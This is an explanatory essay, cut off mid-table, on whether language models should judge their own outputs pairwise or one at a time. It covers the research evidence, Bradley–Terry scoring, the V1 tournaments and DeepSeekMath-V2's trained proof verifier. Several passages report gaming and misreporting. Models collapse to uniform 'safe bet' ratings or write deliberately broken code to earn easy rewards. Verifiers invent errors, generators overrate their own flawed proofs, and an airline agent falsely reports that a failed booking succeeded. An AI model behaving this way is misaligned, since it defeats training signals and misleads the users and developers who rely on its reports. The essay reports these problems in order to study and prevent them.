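# Should an AI judge its own outputs by comparing them or one at a time?

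## The two formats and what each can tell you

A language model can judge an output, such as an essay, a proof or a piece of code, by scoring it or ranking it against others. Researchers call this self-evaluation when the same model produced the output. Developers use self-evaluation to catch mistakes before a user sees them and to pick one answer from many attempts at a problem.

In standalone evaluation, which research papers often call "pointwise" or "absolute" scoring, the judge sees one output and usually gives it a number. In comparative evaluation, the judge sees two or more outputs for the same task together. Comparison is pairwise with two outputs and groupwise with more, and papers often use "listwise" when the judge sees the whole set at once. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that results from one format do not convert reliably into the other.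 For example, an output that scored 5 alone does not always beat one that scored 4 when the judge compares them directly.

A standalone prompt can be very short:

> Here is a problem and a proposed solution. Rate the solution's correctness from 1 to 10.

So can a pairwise one:

> Here is a problem and two proposed solutions, A and B. Which is more likely to be correct? Answer A, B or "tie".

A pairwise prompt shows the judge two solutions together and a standalone prompt shows it one, but both can ask for numeric ratings. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) ask their pairwise judge to rate each of two solutions from 1 to 10, and the higher-rated solution wins. Their standalone prompt uses the same scale for a single solution.

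### Where models judge, and three choices that are easy to confuse

In self-critique, a model writes a draft, looks for faults in it and revises it. The judgment is usually standalone because the model starts with only one draft, but it can also compare the revision with the original and keep the better one. In constitutional feedback, a developer writes principles and a model judges outputs by them, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. A rubric serves the same purpose with a narrower list of criteria. Either format works for constitutional feedback, since the model can judge how well one output meets a principle or which of two outputs meets it better.

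The third setting is the verifier pipeline, in which a model produces many candidates for one task and a verifier, a judge that decides whether an output is correct, looks for one to submit. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that show the potential gain on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of agents at a computer's command line. When success requires at least one of five attempts to work, rather than a single attempt, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rises by 13.0 percentage points and Fable 5.1's by 20.9. A pipeline can only achieve those gains if its verifier can find the attempt that worked. Some pipelines also score half-finished solutions to decide which to continue, and a misjudgment there does more damage because everything the model generates afterwards builds on it.

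In all of these settings, people tend to confuse the format with two other choices, which are whether the judge wrote the output and whether it judges in the conversation where the output was written or in a fresh one. Suppose a user asks a chatbot "are you sure?" and it defends a wrong answer. It has judged a single output, its own, in the same conversation, and any of these three conditions could have made it lenient. One candidate is self-attribution bias, in which a judge rates an output more leniently because the conversation presents it as the judge's own. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments. Singh and colleagues have a model judge its own candidates, with a prompt that contains only the problem and the solutions. In one of the two experiments in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), Llama and Qwen models judged responses written by GPT-4.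 That experiment's findings about format may well apply to self-evaluation, but this is a further inference.

### Four drafts, judged both ways

Suppose a model writes four drafts of a proof and scores each one alone, giving them 9, 9, 9 and 7. If a draft needs at least 8 to pass, the first three pass and the fourth fails. The model can later judge a fifth draft by the same threshold without rescoring the first four. But if it has to submit just one draft, the scores leave a three-way tie, and the program has to break it some other way, perhaps by taking the earliest draft.

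Comparing four drafts in pairs takes six comparisons, and the design in *Mid-Harness* (2026), which helps terminal agents choose their next action, runs all six at once. If A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D, the drafts have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and A is chosen. This breaks the tie, but it no longer shows whether A meets the bar. The same six verdicts could come from four good drafts or from four that deserve scores of 3, 3, 3 and 1, each with a hole in the argument.

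Comparison also doesn't guarantee a clear ranking. Li and colleagues note that model judges can be intransitive, meaning they may rank A above B and B above C, but C above A. If that happens here and all three drafts still beat D, they tie again with two wins each.

The three nines could mean that the drafts are equally good or that the judge missed a difference, and both happen. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can recognise a response that makes appropriate use of what an assistant knows about its user. It includes 403 pairs, each with one right and one faulty response. When judges scored each response alone from 1 to 5, they put the right one ahead in 63.0% of pairs and tied the two in 35.9%. When they compared the two directly, they picked the right one in 89.0% of pairs, so they could find a difference in many of the pairs they had tied. But they also picked the wrong response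 in 11% of pairs, while standalone scores put it ahead in only about 1%. Much of the gain from comparison came from picking a response where standalone scores had tied, and some of those picks were wrong.

Tripathi and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which a tie was the correct verdict. Their responses differed in style but all followed the formatting instructions, and the prompt told the judge to consider only those instructions. Standalone scores matched in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases, depending on the judge. Pairwise judges could declare a tie but did so in 2.4% to 7.3% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar result for two older, small OpenAI models. Their standalone scores for two sets of responses differed on average by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant. In pairwise mode, the same models still picked winners and often reversed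 themselves when asked again. A single pairwise win is therefore weak evidence that the winning response is better.

### Turning wins into scores, and the missing zero

With repeated comparisons one can do better than counting wins. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each candidate $i$ a score $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\exp(s_i) + \exp(s_j)}.$$

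Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A's chance rises to about 52% if it scores 0.1 higher than B, 73% if it scores 1 higher, and 95% if it scores 3 higher. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) uses these probabilities to interpret a judge's inconsistent verdicts. If two candidates have close scores, the model predicts nearly a coin toss, so it is normal for the judge to change its verdict between runs, and the noise averages out. If their scores are far apart, a changed verdict is strong evidence of a mistake.

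Now add the same constant $c$ to every score. Since $\exp(s_i + c) = \exp(c)\exp(s_i)$,

$$\frac{\exp(s_i + c)}{\exp(s_i + c) + \exp(s_j + c)} = \frac{\exp(c)\exp(s_i)}{\exp(c)\,[\exp(s_i) + \exp(s_j)]} = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\exp(s_i) + \exp(s_j)}.$$

Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because the model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 1, of 102 and 101, and of −8 and −9 all give the first candidate a 73% chance of winning, so comparisons can't show which set is right. Software that fits the model has to fix the scores by convention, for instance by making them average zero. More comparisons give better estimates of the gaps between candidates, but they can't show which scores are acceptable, or whether all the candidates are good or all are bad. For example, a prompt in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*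 (2026) requires the judge to answer "no preference" whether two solutions are "equally good or equally flawed".

The constant can also differ from task to task, because comparisons are only between outputs for the same task. A score of 2 on an easy problem may not mean the same thing as a 2 on a hard one. People can miss this with preference models, which look like standalone judges because they score one output at a time. But these models learn from comparisons, which don't set a zero point for the scores.

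Singh and colleagues use the same theory to argue against standalone scoring. They write that the underlying scores in a choice model are fixed only "up to monotonic transformations", and conclude that absolute scores have no common scale. This argument seems too quick to me. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the gaps between scores and leaves only an added constant undetermined, so it allows less freedom than they describe. The result also concerns scores inferred from choices, rather than scores a judge assigns directly.

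A judge that rates outputs against a written scale, where 10 means correct and robust and 1 means incorrect, has a zero point from the start. Experiments are needed to test whether it applies the scale consistently, because the algebra cannot show this.

Comparing outputs ranks them but doesn't establish whether any of them is good. A designer who wants to keep comparison can check this by including a reference answer of known quality among the candidates and seeing which ones beat it, or by evaluating the winner on its own.

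### What comparison costs

Judging $N$ candidates one at a time takes $N$ calls to the model, while comparing every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$. For 16 candidates, that is 16 calls or 120. Adding a seventeenth takes one more call if candidates are judged one at a time and 16 more if they are compared in pairs.

| Calls to the judge | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each candidate alone, once | 4 | 16 | 128 |
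| Every pair, once | 6 | 120 | 8,128 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 12 | 240 | 16,256 |
| Random groups of four, one round | 1 | 4 | 32 |

The third row is there because judges tend to favour an answer because of its position. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports an 8.6-point advantage for the first slot, which is larger than the typical difference between systems that such evaluations try to detect. Running each pair in both orders cancels this advantage but doubles the number of judgements.

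Comparing every pair is rarely necessary. Singh and colleagues run a tournament with 16, 32 or 48 comparisons for 16 candidates. It first gives each candidate at least two opponents, then uses the remaining comparisons on pairs whose scores are close. Buvanesh and colleagues shuffle the candidates into small groups, score each group in one call, and repeat with fresh groups. Counting calls makes this method look somewhat cheaper than it is, because a call with four solutions contains far more text than a call with one. Comparing costs in dollars, as Buvanesh and colleagues also do, is fairer.

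### Why a second option changes the judgment of the first

Psychologists studied the same two formats in people well before language models existed. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and the rest saw only one. According to Read the Sequences' *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, students who saw one dictionary offered an average of $24 for A and $20 for B, while students who saw both offered $19 for A and $27 for B.

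Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who see only one dictionary therefore price it mostly by its cover, while those who see both can compare the numbers of entries and take them into account.

In a further experiment, Hsee had students price two CD players, one with better sound and one that held more discs. Sound quality was given as a distortion percentage, which meant little to most of them. Students priced the better-sounding player higher in joint evaluation ($228 against $204) but lower in separate evaluation ($212 against $256). When Hsee added the range of distortion found on the market, the reversal disappeared, and the better-sounding player was priced higher in both formats. Information about the scale can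 therefore make a hard attribute easier to judge without a comparison, which suggests that a good rubric might help an AI that judges outputs one at a time.

In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) asked students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam score, and varied what the students knew about the exam's scores. With no such information, ratings rose only from 5.13 for the lowest score to 5.84 for the highest. When students knew the best and worst possible scores, ratings rose from 3.04 to 8.30. Students who knew only the average score rated applicants above it higher than those below it, but made little distinction within either group. A judge that knows little more than roughly where the pass mark lies would produce something like 9, 9, 9 and 7.

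Studies of people give solid evidence for the shift in weight and weaker evidence for full reversals. *Choice Bracketing revisited* replicated another of Hsee's studies, about two job candidates, and found a clear preference when each person saw only one candidate but no significant preference when people saw both. Because this evidence comes from people, the hypothesis can only suggest predictions about language models.

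One prediction is that comparison helps when the hard-to-judge attribute is correctness. A subtle error in a long proof is difficult to spot alone, and a second proof that diverges at the faulty step draws attention to it. The other prediction is that comparison does harm when it brings out irrelevant differences that would go unnoticed if each answer were judged alone, such as one answer being somewhat longer or more confident than another. On Hsee's account, a glaring irrelevant feature, like the torn cover, already has its full effect in standalone evaluation, so comparison need not add to it.

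Singh and colleagues give an example of each format choosing the better patch in software repair, where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for a bug and then judged them. One bug was an error message that described a time format wrongly. Pairwise judging chose a patch that corrected the message, while standalone scoring chose one that added help text and left the message as it was. The standalone ranking began with patches 0, 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7, in that order, which looks very much like ties that the program broke by number. On another bug, the standalone judge chose a short, correct fix, while the pairwise judge preferred a longer patch across two files that broke something else. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the more complex patch looking more thorough beside the simple one.

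## The case for comparing outputs with each other

Some researchers think a model choosing among several answers should compare them by default. They argue that a judge learns more from the difference between two answers than from reading either one alone. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* illustrates this with an eye test. An optometrist shows patients two lenses and asks which is better, rather than asking what prescription they need, so patients can answer without knowing any optics. Similarly, a model that couldn't tell whether a hard proof is sound might still be able to tell which of two proofs is sounder.

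The same paper gives an example from a mathematics contest. The problem is to count the ways to place the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours multiply to more than 20, counting rotations as different. One solution fixes the 7 in one place, counts the arrangements and gets 8. The other multiplies that count by the seven places where the 7 could go and gets 56. Each argument sounds plausible alone, but comparing them shows that they differ only by the factor of seven, so the judge can tell which step to check. Five judges compared the solutions, each on a different criterion. Four preferred 56, which is correct, and the fifth, which checked units, had no preference.

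Supporters of comparison also say that standalone scores bunch together, usually near the top of the scale. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this in agents that learn open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. As the agent improves, its plans become more alike, and a judge that scores them one at a time might put them all between 0.8 and 0.9. Singh and colleagues, whose V1 project makes the most developed case for comparison, say the same happens when models judge their own code.

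### When most candidates get full marks

A model that scores its outputs one at a time may give many of them the same top score, a problem Singh and colleagues call score saturation. In one of their examples, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, wrote 16 solutions to a programming problem and scored each from 1 to 10. The task was to match each number in one list with the first number in another list that divides it. Twelve solutions scored 10, but nine of those were wrong, and the only other correct solution scored 3. The selection procedure broke the tie by taking the earliest solution, which checked every possible match and ran too slowly on large inputs. When the same model compared solutions in pairs, it chose a correct one that used a faster search.

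On another problem, 14 of the 16 solutions were correct, so even a random choice would have been right seven times in eight. The model gave 15 of them a 10, including a wrong one that checked the last character inside a stretch of text instead of the next one. That solution came first in the list, so the program submitted it. Pairwise judging put both wrong solutions at the bottom.

In a third case, the standalone judge gave all 16 solutions a 10, though only one was correct. Standalone scoring was credited with choosing the correct solution only because it happened to come first, while pairwise judging chose a wrong one.

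These are hand-picked examples, but *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the problem on a large sample. GPT-5 scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of responses, its standalone scores tied 59.8% of the time, while its pairwise verdicts tied 3.9% of the time. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared the responses in these pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy, so it could often tell apart responses that it had scored the same.

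A stronger judge can be less accurate than a weaker one when scoring outputs one at a time. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges, Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, on descriptions from a reinforcement-learning task, using the reward that followed as the right answer. Flash was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking descriptions in a group, but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring them one at a time. Flash gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so half of the pairs tied on score, compared with 2.7% when it ranked them.

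Scores often cluster near the top of the scale when a model judges outputs one at a time, but this doesn't happen with every model. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The scores from two Qwen3 models clustered near 10, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models used most of the scale.

### How V1-Infer runs a tournament

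V1-Infer is Singh and colleagues' method for choosing one solution from many without running any code or consulting an answer key. The model that wrote the solutions also judges them. In each comparison it reads two solutions, $i$ and $j$, and gives them ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$ from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins. The comparison also gets a weight, which is larger when the ratings are further apart:

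$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ \tau\right).$$

The 9 is the largest possible gap between two ratings, so a 10 against a 1 has a weight of 1. Singh and colleagues set the minimum weight, $\tau$, at 0.1. Ratings are whole numbers, so a one-point gap gives a weight of 0.11, and the minimum applies only to ties.

Each solution's overall score is its weighted win rate:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}},$$

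where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if solution $i$ won, 0.5 if it tied and 0 if it lost, and the sums cover every opponent it has met. Suppose the model compares three drafts:

| Comparison | Ratings | Winner | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 and 5 | A | 3/9 |
| A and C | 6 and 7 | C | 1/9 |
| B and C | 5 and 9 | C | 4/9 |

A won a comparison with weight 3/9 and lost one with weight 1/9, so its win rate is 3/9 divided by 4/9, or 0.75. B lost twice and gets 0. C won twice and gets 1, so the program submits C. If every win counted equally, A would have 0.5 and the order would be the same. Weighting can change the order when a draft wins narrowly and loses badly. For example, a draft that beats two rivals by one point each and loses to a third by six wins two of its three comparisons but has a weighted win rate of 0.25.

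Draft A got an 8 next to B and a 6 next to C. The prompt defines the scale the same way each time, but the judge can still rate a draft differently depending on which other draft it is compared with. V1-Infer can work with these ratings because it uses only the difference between the two ratings in each comparison.

The rest of the method decides which pairs to compare. In the coverage phase, the program compares every solution with at least two others, so that one unlucky comparison doesn't determine its result. The first pairings are random. After that, the program pairs each solution that has had too few comparisons with a new opponent, choosing the one whose current win rate is closest.

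The program uses the remaining comparisons for a Swiss phase, named after chess tournaments in which players face others with similar records. It sorts the solutions by win rate and works down the list, pairing each solution with whichever of the next eight has the closest win rate. If several are equally close, it favors a pair it hasn't compared yet. Singh and colleagues reason that comparing closely matched solutions gives the most information, because the result of a lopsided comparison is predictable. After each round, the program updates the win rates and sorts again.

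Giving each of 16 solutions two opponents takes 16 comparisons. This uses up the smallest budget Singh and colleagues tested, so the Swiss phase runs only with the larger budgets of 32 and 48. To check whether careful pairing helps, they ran the 48-comparison version with random pairs. Random pairing lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 76.3% to 72.5% on LiveCodeBench-v6, a set of recent programming problems.

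### What comparison gained

GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 solutions to each of the 165 competitive programming problems in CodeContests. Its accuracy was 66.1% when it chose among them by scoring each one alone and 73.3% when it compared them with each other using V1-Infer, a difference of 12 problems. The gain was 8.6 points on an earlier LiveCodeBench set and 10.0 points on problems from HMMT, a mathematics contest for school students. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained between 4.3 and 6.7 points on the same three benchmarks.

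Singh and colleagues tested software repair on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from Python projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each bug and judged them using only the bug report and the code changes. Submitting the first patch fixed 26.3% of the bugs, standalone scoring fixed 28.3% and pairwise judging fixed 33.3%. Compared with submitting the first patch, standalone scoring fixed about six more bugs and pairwise judging fixed about 21 more.

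One of those bugs shows how a judge can miss even an obvious error when it looks at one patch at a time. Two patches added the same check before a line of code, but one lacked the indentation that Python requires on the line after the check. The judge chose the broken patch when it scored each one separately and the working patch when it compared the two.

Comparison had more computation in these tests. For 16 solutions, the standalone judge called the model 16 times, while V1-Infer called it up to 48 times. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another test that gave each method 64 calls for writing and judging combined. The standalone method wrote 32 solutions and scored them all, while V1-Infer wrote 16 and made 48 comparisons. Averaged over the coding benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached about 33% with standalone scores and 45% with comparison. This test is fairer, but it omits an obvious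 alternative, scoring each of the 16 solutions three times. Averaging repeated scores breaks many ties, so it might have closed some of the gap.

They also tested comparison and standalone scoring inside recursive self-aggregation, a method in which a model repeatedly merges groups of its own solutions into new ones. Merging can lose a correct solution that few others resemble. Every second round, the model judged its 16 current solutions and kept the best eight. On the 2025 AIME, another mathematics contest, accuracy reached 93.3% when the model chose the eight by comparison, and merging alone took longer to reach a similar level. Choosing them by standalone score was slower than merging alone.

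Other groups have since found gains too, mostly smaller ones. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, used V1-Infer and standalone scoring as baselines for their own method. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments* includes a test in which a model judged its own solutions by a fixed set of criteria. In one condition it approved or rejected each solution on each criterion, and in the other it picked the better of two solutions on each criterion.

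| Source | Task | Standalone | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | CodeContests, GPT-OSS-20B | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| Singh and colleagues | CodeContests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| Singh and colleagues | SWE-bench Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| Kwok and colleagues | SWE-bench Lite | 29.7% | 31.0% |
| Kwok and colleagues | AIME | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Kwok and colleagues | HMMT | 63.5% | 73.3% |
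| *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments* | HMMT, GPT-5-mini | 29.0% | 35.5% |
| *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments* | HMMT, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.3% | 38.7% |

Comparison wins in every row, but its margin on SWE-bench Lite shrinks from 5 points to 1.3 when another group runs the test. The standalone judge in the last two rows was also at a disadvantage because it could only approve or reject on each criterion, so many solutions were bound to get the same number of approvals.

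Extra comparisons soon stop helping. Kwok and colleagues gave V1-Infer 20 attempts at each of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2. Picking an attempt at random would have succeeded 52.6% of the time. V1-Infer succeeded 64.6% of the time with 20 comparisons per task and 65.6% with 60, and further comparisons did not improve the result.

*Mid-Harness* tested the formats on a harder kind of judgment. At each step of a command-line task, a model with 9 billion parameters proposed eight next actions and then judged which to take, before seeing what any of them would do. It completed 50.0% of tasks without judging, 51.0% when choosing from the whole list at once, only slightly more than that with standalone scoring, and 54.8% with pairwise comparison. Pairwise comparison beat standalone scoring by just under four points, but the judge wrote 18 times as much text, about 126,000 tokens per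 run compared with 7,000.

Using a stronger judge helped far more than changing the format. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, chose from the same kind of list, the small model's success rate rose to 68.0%. Most of the useful actions were already among the candidates, but the small model couldn't recognise them in any format.

Comparison did worse in some tests. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments*, a pairwise judge that simply asked which solution was better did worse than approving solutions one at a time against criteria in nine of ten tests, even with five votes per comparison. Comparison did better only when it used the same criteria, so in those tests a good rubric helped more than seeing a second solution. Landesberg found that, with a strict count of the text each method used, comparing all pairs among four responses did worse than scoring each response alone, both for GPT-4.1-mini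 and, in a small pilot, for GPT-5. That result is hard to reconcile with the large gains on single pairs, and it is a good reason to test a full selection method before adopting it.

### Training a model to compare its own solutions

V1-Infer uses models without further training. Singh and colleagues also developed V1-PairRL, which trains a model both to write solutions and to compare them. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In each round, the model writes four solutions to a programming problem, and tests show which ones work. The model then rates pairs of those solutions. It earns equally weighted rewards for writing correct solutions and for rating them accurately.

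Let $y_i$ be 1 if solution $i$ passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and let $v_i$ be the model's rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The reward for rating solutions A and B is

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{I}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big).$$

The term $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the rating is within 0.2 of the truth and 0 otherwise, so a rating adds to the reward only if it is at least 0.8 for a correct solution or at most 0.2 for a wrong one. If the model rates a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, the reward is 0.9. If it rates the wrong one 0.5 instead, the reward drops to 0.45.

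Singh and colleagues added this cutoff, which gives a rating of 0.5 no reward, because of a failure they call the "safe bet" collapse. Without the cutoff, a model that rates every solution 0.5 earns a reward of 0.5 every time, whatever the truth is. Committing to the likelier verdict would earn at least as much on average, but the middle rating is never badly wrong, and training settled on it. A judge that gives every solution the same rating can't be used to choose between them.

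The other failure happens because the same model writes the solutions and rates them. Rating two failed solutions is easy if both are blank, so a model rewarded for such pairs can learn to write blank or obviously broken code and correctly rate it near 0, which makes its programming worse. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues use only pairs with at least one correct solution.

V1-PointRL trains in the same way as V1-PairRL, including the cutoff, but rates one solution at a time. After training with each method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions per problem and chose one. V1-PairRL reached 53.9% on the earlier LiveCodeBench set, compared with 47.4% for V1-PointRL. V1-PairRL also led by 6.8 points on the later set and 7.3 on CodeContests. Each model chose its final answer in the format it had trained on, so these figures don't separate the effect of training from the effect of format.

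The accuracy of a single attempt, with no judging, separates the two effects better. V1-PairRL beat ordinary reinforcement learning on this measure by 2.9 and 2.7 points on the two LiveCodeBench sets and by 8.7 on CodeContests, although the ordinary method trained on eight solutions per problem rather than four. It also beat V1-PointRL by about 6 points on CodeContests. Learning to compare solutions seems to have made the model better at writing them. Judging fresh solutions during training also helped, since a version trained on comparisons of solutions written before training began did worse on all three benchmarks. These results come from one small model and one kind of task, so they are weaker evidence than the results for V1-Infer.

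Zhang and colleagues have a different reason for using comparison in training. A common training method takes a group of scores, subtracts the average and divides by the spread. If four travel plans score 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86, the best one gets the same reward as it would if the scores were 0.75, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.95. Small differences in score become large differences in reward, even when they are only noise. In an example from their training, the scores for a single plan varied between runs about as much as the scores for different plans did. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the scores with rankings from a tournament. Singh and colleagues leave out the division in V1-PairRL, which also stops the noise from growing but can't recover a difference missing from the judge's scores.

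### Why comparison helps

Singh and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that standalone scores lack a common scale. This relies on the Bradley–Terry model's account of scores inferred from comparisons, so it doesn't show that scores a judge assigns directly must fail. Even if those scores did lack a common scale across problems, that wouldn't explain why judges using them choose badly among solutions to the same problem. If a judge scores every solution to an easy problem two points too high, for example, the best one still comes first unless the extra points push several solutions up to 10, where they tie. Landesberg's results fit this. Adjusting judges' scores to match the reference labels, while keeping their order, raised the overall correlation by about 23% but didn't improve the choice of response, since such an adjustment can't separate equal scores.

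V1-PairRL also counts against the theory. It rewards the model for rating every correct solution near 1 and every wrong one near 0, which is an absolute standard, rather than for picking the better solution. The model learned to judge well this way, so the second solution evidently helps in some way other than by replacing an absolute scale with a relative one.

The measured ties are much better evidence for comparison than the theory is, although some of them come from how programs read a judge's score. A model that prints "5" has usually given some probability to 4. If it puts 90% on 5 for one solution and 60% for another, with the rest on 4, the averages are 4.9 and 4.6, but it will usually print 5 for both. Kwok and colleagues use the average instead of the printed score. In one example, a judge compared two attempts to speed up a database query and rated both from 1 to 5. The printed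 ratings tied in 88 of 100 runs and favoured the correct attempt in the other 12. Breaking each tie with a coin toss would have raised that to about 56. The averages never tied and favoured the correct attempt in 69 runs, or 77 with a 20-level scale.

The judge in that example saw both attempts together, so comparison doesn't always prevent ties. Across Terminal-Bench, printed ratings for two attempts in the same prompt tied 26.7% of the time. A standalone judge would probably also tie less often if programs read its scores this way. Kwok and colleagues use averages to score single attempts, for instance to track an agent's progress, but these tie rates come from prompts that show two attempts.

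Comparison seems to do more than break ties, which finer standalone scores could mostly do too. When Landesberg excluded pairs with tied standalone scores, GPT-5's standalone scores agreed with the reference labels on 75.2% of pairs and its pairwise verdicts on 81.1%. The remaining pairs were probably the easier ones, so the real advantage may be larger than six points.

In some of Singh and colleagues' examples, the standalone judge also simply misjudged solutions. On one problem with a single correct solution out of 16, it gave that solution an 8 and a wrong one a 10. The correct one won all its comparisons. Another example is less convincing. Two solutions listed as correct scored only 3 and 4, while a wrong one scored 6. But the code printed for one of those two tries every way of cutting a list in three. For a list of 300,000 numbers, the largest the problem allows, that takes tens of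 billions of steps, so a low score looks reasonable.

V1's examples of saturated scores on programming problems all come from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. GPT-OSS-20B spread its scores widely on research mathematics, yet it gained more from comparison than the Qwen model did on all three benchmarks where V1 gives figures for both. GPT-OSS-20B may score code differently from mathematics. If it doesn't, ties can't account for most of its improvement, and the likelier explanation is that a second solution made it clear which step to check, as in the circle problem.

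## The case for judging each output alone

Many decisions concern a single output. A coding agent has to decide whether its patch is finished, and a model with one draft of a proof has to decide whether to submit it or keep working. People who favour standalone evaluation point out that ranking outputs can't answer these questions. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service agent for a simulated airline that tried to book a flight, got an error because the payment didn't add up, and told the customer that the booking had succeeded. If a judge compared this attempt with one in which the agent never tried to book, it could prefer either, even though neither would get the customer a ticket.

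A judge that sees one output at a time can hold it to a fixed standard, such as "every step is justified", regardless of what else the model has written. It can list errors for the model to fix. It can also reject every candidate, so that the system keeps searching or reports that it has no answer. Quinn and colleagues add that passing a failed attempt does more harm than failing a good one, because the first may put a broken agent into use while the second only makes the developer try again. Developers can raise the judge's pass mark so that it passes fewer failed attempts.

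The most developed example is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language and to grade them. Developers often train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, but this works badly for proofs. A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check.

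### Training a verifier to find errors

Shao and colleagues began with a verifier that reads one problem and one proof, with no reference solution. It lists the errors it finds and then gives the proof one of three scores:

- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous
- 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but there are minor errors or missing details
- 0 if there is a fatal error or a serious gap

To get training data, they collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. If the mathematicians gave a proof the score $s$ and the verifier gave it $s'$, the verifier's reward was

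$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

For example, a verifier that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof earns 0.5, and one that gives it 1 earns nothing.

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier could earn it by correctly giving a flawed proof 0 while describing errors that aren't there. Anyone who used its report to revise the proof would be misled. Shao and colleagues fixed this with meta-verification, in which another judge checks whether the errors in the verifier's report are real and justify the score. The report gets 0 if none of its errors are real, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are real, the score fits them, and the wording is accurate. The verifier's reward is then $R_{\text{score}}$ multiplied by this grade, so invented errors reduce it even when the score is right.

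With meta-verification, the average grade of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The same meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these grades, so the real improvement was probably smaller.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, ran a more independent test on university-level proofs that experts had marked. They trained one verifier with a reward for correct verdicts and another with a reward that also depended on its reasons. The first rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs and the second 72.1%, while both accepted about 66% of valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is suggestive at best. Results on their larger set of 888 proofs show why reasons matter. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it did so with an explanation that matched the experts'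 only 55.1% of the time.

### Rewarding a model for admitting that its proof is wrong

Shao and colleagues next trained a proof generator, using the verifier's score as its reward. When they prompted it to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could improve its proofs when the verifier identified the errors, so an inability to understand them doesn't fully explain its poor assessments. Self-attribution bias may have contributed, since the generator was judging something it had just written.

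They then changed the reward so that it also covered the self-assessment. The generator writes a proof, lists the proof's errors and gives it a score $s'$. The verifier gives the proof its own score $s$, which becomes $R_Y$. If the response follows the required format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z, \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \times R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verification grade for the self-assessment. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. If the format and the meta-verification grade are both perfect, the possible rewards include these:

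| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward for the proof | Reward for the self-assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
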